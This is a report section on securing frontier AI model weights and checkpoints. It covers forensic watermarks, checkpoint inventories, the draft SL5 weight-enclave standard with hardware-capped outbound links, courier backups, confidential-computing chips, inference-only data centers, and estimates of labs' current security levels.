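A forensic watermark is a pattern of small changes to the weights, so it can survive some conversions that make a hash useless. Brown and colleagues tested one that carries a 128-bit message recording the time and the copy's origin, such as a data center or server. If each copy has a different message, the owner can find out which copy leaked.

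The method spreads each bit of the message over many randomly chosen weights. If *R* weights carry one bit and *σ* is the standard deviation of the layer's weights, each weight changes by

$$\gamma=\frac{6\sigma}{\sqrt{R}}$$

Some weights go up and others go down, in a secret pattern. To read the bit, the owner adds up the chosen weights after reversing the sign of those that the pattern lowered. The original values mostly cancel out, leaving random noise of about *σ*√*R*. The changes all add up in the same direction:

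$$R\gamma=6\sigma\sqrt{R}$$

The signal is therefore about six times as large as the noise. With 10,000 weights per bit, each weight must change by only 6 percent of the standard deviation.

Computing the watermark took 0.1 seconds on one A100 GPU. After fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens, Brown and colleagues misread fewer than 3 percent of the watermark's bits, and an error-correcting code recovered the entire message. They watermarked only one layer and assumed that others would behave the same way.

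This was a mild test. In the same paper's compression experiments, the simulated thief retrained the model on at least 40 times as many tokens. The researchers also didn't test whether someone could deliberately remove the watermark.

| What happens to the weights | Likely effect on the watermark |
|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning | The message survived in the one test |
| Rounding to 4 bits | It probably survives, because the rounding errors also tend to cancel out |
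| Heavy compression and long retraining | Unknown |
| Rearranging the weights | The owner can't read it without first restoring the original order |
| Comparing two differently marked copies | The thief can see where they differ, and may be able to erase the marks |
| Distillation into a new model | The new model has none of the original weights, so the watermark is gone |

Watermarks that differ between copies are particularly vulnerable to a thief who steals more than one copy. Two copies of the same checkpoint are identical except for their watermarks, so the thief can compare them to find which weights to change. A company can reduce this danger by not storing two marked copies behind the same security control.

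The developer also needs the leaked weights to read the message. Mistral could examine Miqu because the leaker had published it, but if a government used a stolen model in secret, the developer would have no weights to examine. Even a clear result identifies only the copy that leaked, so if 50 people had access to that copy, investigators would still need the access logs to find the person responsible.

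Watermarks are therefore most useful for copies that leave the company, such as the 11 held by cloud partners and a government in the earlier example. They can't stop someone who has decided to leak a copy, but a partner who knows that a leaked copy can be traced back may guard it more carefully. They would add little to crash-recovery checkpoints that all stay in the same protected storage for an hour.

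### Is a complete inventory a map for thieves?

An attacker who steals a complete inventory learns where every copy is, and perhaps which checkpoints never had refusal training. The company has to weigh this danger against the thefts it can prevent by finding and deleting stray copies.

In the invented example from the first section, a main copy and ten leftover checkpoints on separate systems had a combined 19.1 percent chance of theft in a year. Suppose an inventory lets the company find and delete five of the leftovers, which lowers the chance to 10.5 percent. Suppose also that there is a 1 percent chance that someone steals the inventory and always manages to take a copy with its help. The total is then

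$$1-(1-0.105)(1-0.01)\approx 11.4\%$$

The risk from the inventory would have to reach almost 10 percent a year to cancel out the benefit. But a company that makes the inventory and deletes nothing takes on that extra risk for much less benefit.

Keeping no inventory also hinders the company's own security team more than it hinders intruders. An intruder with broad access can search the storage accounts directly, and Wiz found Microsoft's exposed files by scanning the internet.

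The company can still make a stolen inventory less useful. It should keep passwords and encryption keys out of the records and store exact file locations in a separate database. Training jobs need permission to add records but not to read other teams' records, and only a few people need to search the full inventory. Nobody should be able to erase or rewrite old records, since an intruder could use that ability to hide a copy.

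A few false records in the inventory can serve as traps. For example, a record might list a helpful-only model in a bucket that no real job uses. No employee would have a reason to open that bucket, so any attempt to open it would alert the security team that someone may be using the inventory to look for weights.

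## The SL5 standard: keeping checkpoints inside a weight enclave

A company has far fewer copies to track if its checkpoints never leave one building. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules that come close to this. They would put every system that can read a company's most important weights in an isolated zone, the weight enclave, whose outgoing connection is too slow to carry the weights away in any useful time. The enclave rules cover training but don't mention checkpoints, so most of the consequences for checkpoints have to be inferred.

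### A first draft, aimed at 2028 or 2029

The draft was written for the SL5 Task Force, a group of AI companies' security staff, data center operators, chip providers and government specialists. The group is a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, according to the institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. It had about 40 members when Thiergart described it in May 2025, and its technical track alone now has 100. The draft's acknowledgments name senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, but note that they don't necessarily endorse everything in the document.

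The SL5 standard is still a draft (version 0.1, March 2026), and companies don't have to follow it. The US government's own effort, NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), is also still a draft, released publicly in July. It examines threats and security gaps in AI data centers and gives basic recommendations.

The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. It adds requirements to NIST's general catalog of security controls, and a company would still need most of the controls in existing high-security standards.

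Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. That is 100 times the people and about 1,000 times the budget of the outside threat in the EU Code. Their standard is meant mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research. Such a company gets much of a model's value by using it internally, so it loses less by cutting the model off from the internet.

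### How the enclave works

The design has two layers. The outer layer, the SL5 network, has no connection to any outside network, though it can link several of the company's sites through encrypted lines. The inner layer consists of weight enclaves, which are smaller zones within the SL5 network. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and no network cable may connect two enclaves directly.

Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed can run in an enclave, and nobody can run commands there interactively. Ordinary research code, including experiments that AI models write and run, stays in restricted environments in the outer network. Anyone who enters an enclave without an escort needs the highest of five vetting levels. Two authorized people must be present at all times, and two people must approve any operation on the weights.

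Data leaves the enclave through a connection whose speed is limited by hardware. Any transfer too large for that connection has to use encrypted drives.

The cap is in hardware because an intruder can change software. Someone with administrator rights on a router can raise a traffic limit that is only a setting. But if the electronics can't send more than 10 megabits per second, an intruder who controls every server in the enclave can't send data out any faster, whether or not the company notices the theft.

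Someone could also get around the cap by carrying a drive out, finding a second connection, or tampering with the limiting device before the company installs it. Other parts of the draft address these risks with guarded double doors, a ban on wireless devices, and inspection of critical hardware.

### When a cap is low enough to help

Thiergart and colleagues state a condition for relying on the cap: the weights have to be much larger than the outputs that must leave. Let *O* be the data the company needs to send out each day, *W* the size of the smallest useful compressed copy of the weights, and *D* the number of days a theft should take. The cap has to be at least *O* per day but no more than *W/D*, so it can work only if

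$$O\le\frac{W}{D}$$

For the 405-billion-weight model compressed 16-fold, *W* is about 0.05 TB. To make a theft take at least a year, the company must send out no more than 139 MB a day, or about 35 million tokens at four bytes each. That gives 1,000 employees 35,000 tokens each, which is more than most people would read in a day. An AI agent can write that much in minutes, so a company that automates its research would soon reach the limit.

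The draft suggests that the company send less by removing the model's internal reasoning from its answers, combining results before sending them, or having the model send only a plan for weaker models outside the enclave to carry out. If the condition still doesn't hold, the company needs other controls. The draft lists the specific speed as an open question.

Checkpoint traffic is far too large for any such cap, so checkpoint storage has to be inside the enclave.

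### What would have to move inside

| Activity or data | Where it would be | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training, fine-tuning, running the model, interpretability work on the weights | Inside the enclave | Stated in the draft |
| Tests that need the weights themselves | Inside | Inferred from the rule on direct access |
| Tests that only send questions and read answers | Outside the enclave, within the SL5 network | Inferred; the draft allows such access to the model |
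| Checkpoint storage | Inside | Inferred, since a storage server has direct access to the weights |
| Cloud storage bucket outside the network | Nowhere | Inferred from the ban on outside connections |
| Automatic copy in a second region | Nowhere | Inferred from the cap and the ban on direct links between enclaves |
| Inventory records and test scores | Could leave through the cap | Inferred from their small size |

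The rules apply to "covered models," those above a capability threshold that the company sets. A checkpoint from the first days of training would probably fall below it. But the company can't easily move a running job from an ordinary data center into an enclave when the model crosses the threshold, so it would have to start the run in the enclave and treat every checkpoint as covered.

In the earlier example, 40 copies of one model were spread over 23 places. Under the draft, the number of places could fall to two, the enclave and a vault for backup drives. Many copies might remain in the enclave, but all would be behind the same controls. Most of the reduction comes from no longer serving the model to customers, since the SL5 network can't contain any system the public can reach. The company would have to sell access to weaker models, or wait to sell access to this one until it no longer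 considered the model dangerous enough to fall under the standard.

Interpretability researchers would probably notice the change most. They often explore a model by running a few lines of code, looking at the result and trying something else. In an enclave, they would have to submit each program for testing and signing. Developing their methods first on a small open model outside the enclave would reduce the number of submissions, but it wouldn't help with surprises that appear only in the large model.

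### Backups by courier

A second site can keep a copy of the checkpoints in case of fire, but the copy has to arrive on drives, much as the weights of OpenAI's o3 did at Los Alamos.

Suppose the company sends one 5.67 TB checkpoint a day. Copying it to encrypted drives at 2 GB per second takes 47 minutes. If checks and travel take about three more hours, the copy is safe about four hours after the training job saves the checkpoint. A fire just after a delivery would then destroy 4 hours of training progress, and a fire just before the next delivery would destroy 28 hours. The average loss would be 16 hours.

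With continuous replication, the company would instead send checkpoints back to back over a 40-gigabit-per-second connection, each taking 19 minutes. A fire would erase 19 to 38 minutes of training. The last column of the table assumes an invented 1 percent chance per year of losing the site, or 0.15 percent over a 54-day run.

| Method | Checkpoints sent in 54 days | Average training lost if the site is destroyed | Most training lost | Expected loss over the run |
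|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous replication | About 4,000 | 28 minutes | 38 minutes | 2.5 seconds |
| Drives every day | 54 | 16 hours | 28 hours | 85 seconds |
| Drives every week | 7 | 88 hours | 172 hours | 8 minutes |

Without replication, a disaster would destroy 34 times as much training, but the expected loss is still under a minute and a half. At $2 per GPU-hour, 16 hours on 16,384 GPUs cost about half a million dollars. A fire that caused this loss would also destroy the GPUs, which cost far more. After an ordinary crash, the job can still recover from storage inside the enclave.

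The trips are a bigger concern than the lost training. Each trip takes a full checkpoint out of the company's most secure building and needs two people's approval. The cap can't stop the drives' 32-byte key from leaking, so the company has to keep the key away from both the couriers and the network connecting the sites.

Weekly trips look better than daily ones on these figures, since they expose 47 fewer shipments and add about six minutes of expected loss. This changes if the company fears deliberate destruction, which could be much more likely than 1 percent a year for a model that a rival state wants to stop. The company also needs a second enclave with enough GPUs to continue the run. Without one, the drives would preserve the work, but nobody could resume it until the company built a new site.

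### Training at several sites

A daily delivery is enough for backups, but training across two sites requires much faster exchanges. In ordinary training, the sites have to combine their gradients after every step. For the 405-billion-weight model, the gradients take up 0.81 TB at 16 bits each. At 4.58 seconds per step, an earlier estimate for Llama 3, each site would have to send about 1.4 terabits per second. A connection of 10 megabits per second would take about a week to send the gradients for one step.

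Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may be infeasible under their rules. They offer one speculative alternative, in which sites do reinforcement learning separately and exchange gradients on drives once a day. At Llama 3's training pace, each site would take about 19,000 steps between exchanges. Researchers have trained models with hundreds of steps between exchanges, but 19,000 would give the sites' copies of the model far more time to diverge.

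Reinforcement learning would probably be affected less because its steps are slower and most of the computing goes into generating practice attempts. At the peak of Reflection's run, more than four fifths of the GPUs were generating these attempts. But those GPUs were useful because they received new weights quickly. If a second site received new weights only once a day, it would generate attempts with an outdated version of the model.

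The draft leaves open whether a long-distance connection could be safe enough for weights if it used several encryption devices in a row from different makers. It already requires two such devices on each link between sites in the outer network. If they prove good enough, the standard could relax its rule about drives. Until then, a company that plans to train across several sites has a strong reason to reject this part of the standard or to build one very large site.

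### Chips that hide the weights from their own servers

Within the enclave, the server that contains a GPU can normally read whatever the GPU sends to host memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. A chip runs the program in protected memory that the server's administrators can't read, and proves to others which software it is running. RAND's 2024 report strongly recommends the technology for SL4 and SL5, according to Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

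The proof, called attestation, works in three steps:

1. When the chip starts, it measures its software and signs the result with a secret key that its manufacturer built in.
2. A key service checks the signature and compares the result with a list of approved software.
3. If they match, the service releases the key that decrypts the weights.

NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes such a design for running finished models. The model's decryption key goes to a protected virtual machine, so the host can run the service but can't read the weights. Every program that handles unencrypted weights has to run inside the protected part.

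That would include the programs that save checkpoints, unless they receive data that is already encrypted. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator, the GPU or similar chip that does the arithmetic, to encrypt everything before the host can access it. If this worked for checkpoints, administrators could not read the copies in host memory, on neighboring machines or on local disks. This is an inference from the general rule, and nobody has shown it working at the speed of a large training run.

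Current chips fall short of the draft's requirements. A white paper on confidential inference by Anthropic and Irregular describes building the protection into the accelerator or extending a protected area on the server's main processor to the accelerator. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor to isolate memory and verify code, according to Thiergart and colleagues, who want the accelerator to do both by itself. Commercial designs also don't try to defend against physical attacks, such as opening the chip to read its memory.

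Approved operations can also be harmful in combination, which is a harder problem. For example, one signed program might copy data from one area of memory to another, while a second program sends the contents of that second area out as an answer. An intruder who controls the order in which programs run could use the two to send out weights. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, has the chip check that tasks run in an approved sequence. Developers could also merge many operations into one larger program and verify that it can't leak anything. This needs no help from the chip maker but makes the software harder to write. It is unclear whether either method would work for training or interpretability, where the sequence of operations changes often.

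elsiejang1 argues in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that when a company uses several kinds of chips, its weights are only as safe as the least secure chip and data center that handle them. A checkpoint moved to a different kind of chip would lose any protection that chip lacks.

OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest is also an open standard for tying weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). Chip makers take years to develop new security features, so a company that wants them by 2028 has to be asking for them already.

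### A building for finished models only

A company can avoid most of these difficulties if it needs to protect only a finished model. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 buildings that only run trained models. They would use strictly separated systems, data diodes (connections that physically carry data in only one direction), and protocols mathematically proved to behave as intended.

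Such a building never updates the weights, so it has no training checkpoints and no optimizer state. In the running example, it needs only the 0.81 TB of working weights. If it burns down, the company can replace them with another copy of the same file. Its software can also stay fixed, unlike a training team's code, which changes constantly.

| | Weight enclave used for training | RAND's inference data center |
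|---|---|---|
| New weights created inside | At every step | None |
| Checkpoints to store | Many | None |
| Backups that have to leave | Regular drives | None, if the developer keeps the original |
| Software | Changes after testing and signing | Fixed |
| Readiness | Target of 2028 or 2029; some chips still missing | Possible with existing technology, according to RAND |

RAND recommends these buildings for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It doesn't expect them to suit most users, because of their limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. They also can't protect a model before it arrives, so if the developer trained it in an ordinary data center, a thief can steal a checkpoint from there.

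### Cost, speed and feasibility

Secure buildings, shielded equipment and vetted staff are expensive, and a company that pays for them competes with others that don't. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy institute IAPS, argues that companies save money by including security from the start, and that some features can't be added later. That is a good reason to plan early, but it doesn't show that companies can afford the total. IAPS also argues that companies spend too little because others, including the country as a whole, bear part of the harm from a breach. If so, a company's refusal to pay is weak evidence that the protection isn't worth its price.

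Delay is a more serious objection for a training team. Meta's Llama 3 run stopped 54 times in 54 days because of software bugs. Spending an hour to test and sign each fix before restarting would have taken 54 of the run's 1,296 hours, or about 4 percent. The actual loss could be smaller, because some of those stops needed no new code, or larger, because review against a state attacker could take much longer than an hour. Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the delay by keeping quick experiments outside the enclave. Their six-month activation target also lets a company prepare the buildings and chips now and accept the slower work only when a model requires it.

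A company may be unable to meet the standard alone. Private employers can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and the draft leaves open whether their vetting could ever be good enough for SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program for hardware, software, staff and buildings. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher's *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (2026) likewise calls security at leading AI companies a government responsibility. Neither proposal would by itself solve the technical problems with chips or multi-site training.

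A company could also adopt an easier version of the standard and call it SL5. Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the building. The draft lists whether this gives real assurance as an open question. Outside inspection would be a better test, at least of the hardware cap, which an inspector can measure.

The schedule may be too slow even if everything works. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5 unless something changes. OpenAI has said it expects automated researchers by 2028, the first year of the task force's target.

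### The level that laboratories aim for

Anthropic's stated goal for the industry is lower than SL5. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that protecting models that can automate AI research would likely take security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow this recommendation if its competitors don't. It does commit to completing ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, and it had begun two by April. In October, it reported that it had examined which systems would take longest to adapt for work on an isolated network. The task force recommends the same kind of early preparation.

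A reader of *The Checklist*, an online essay about what AI safety will require, objected to a similar SL4 goal. *The Checklist* predicts that the weights of transformative AI will be among the most sought-after resources in history. The reader argued that states would then make top-priority attempts to steal them, which SL4 isn't designed to stop. The objection applies equally to Anthropic's recommendation, unless powerful states agree to rules that remove their reason to steal the weights.

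Both Anthropic and OpenAI are still well below either level. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported assessments that put them at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The ratings come from two unnamed people, and Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic had said in its August report that no leading developer's security, including its own, was good enough against state attackers using new methods.

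Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, also puts both companies below full SL3. Mehta reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen says they would need to isolate systems, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict employees' access, which could slow development. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading companies were moving from SL2 to SL3. If both estimates are right, OpenAI and Anthropic have gained less than one level in a year and a half, and the task force's target gives them two to three years to gain the next two levels.
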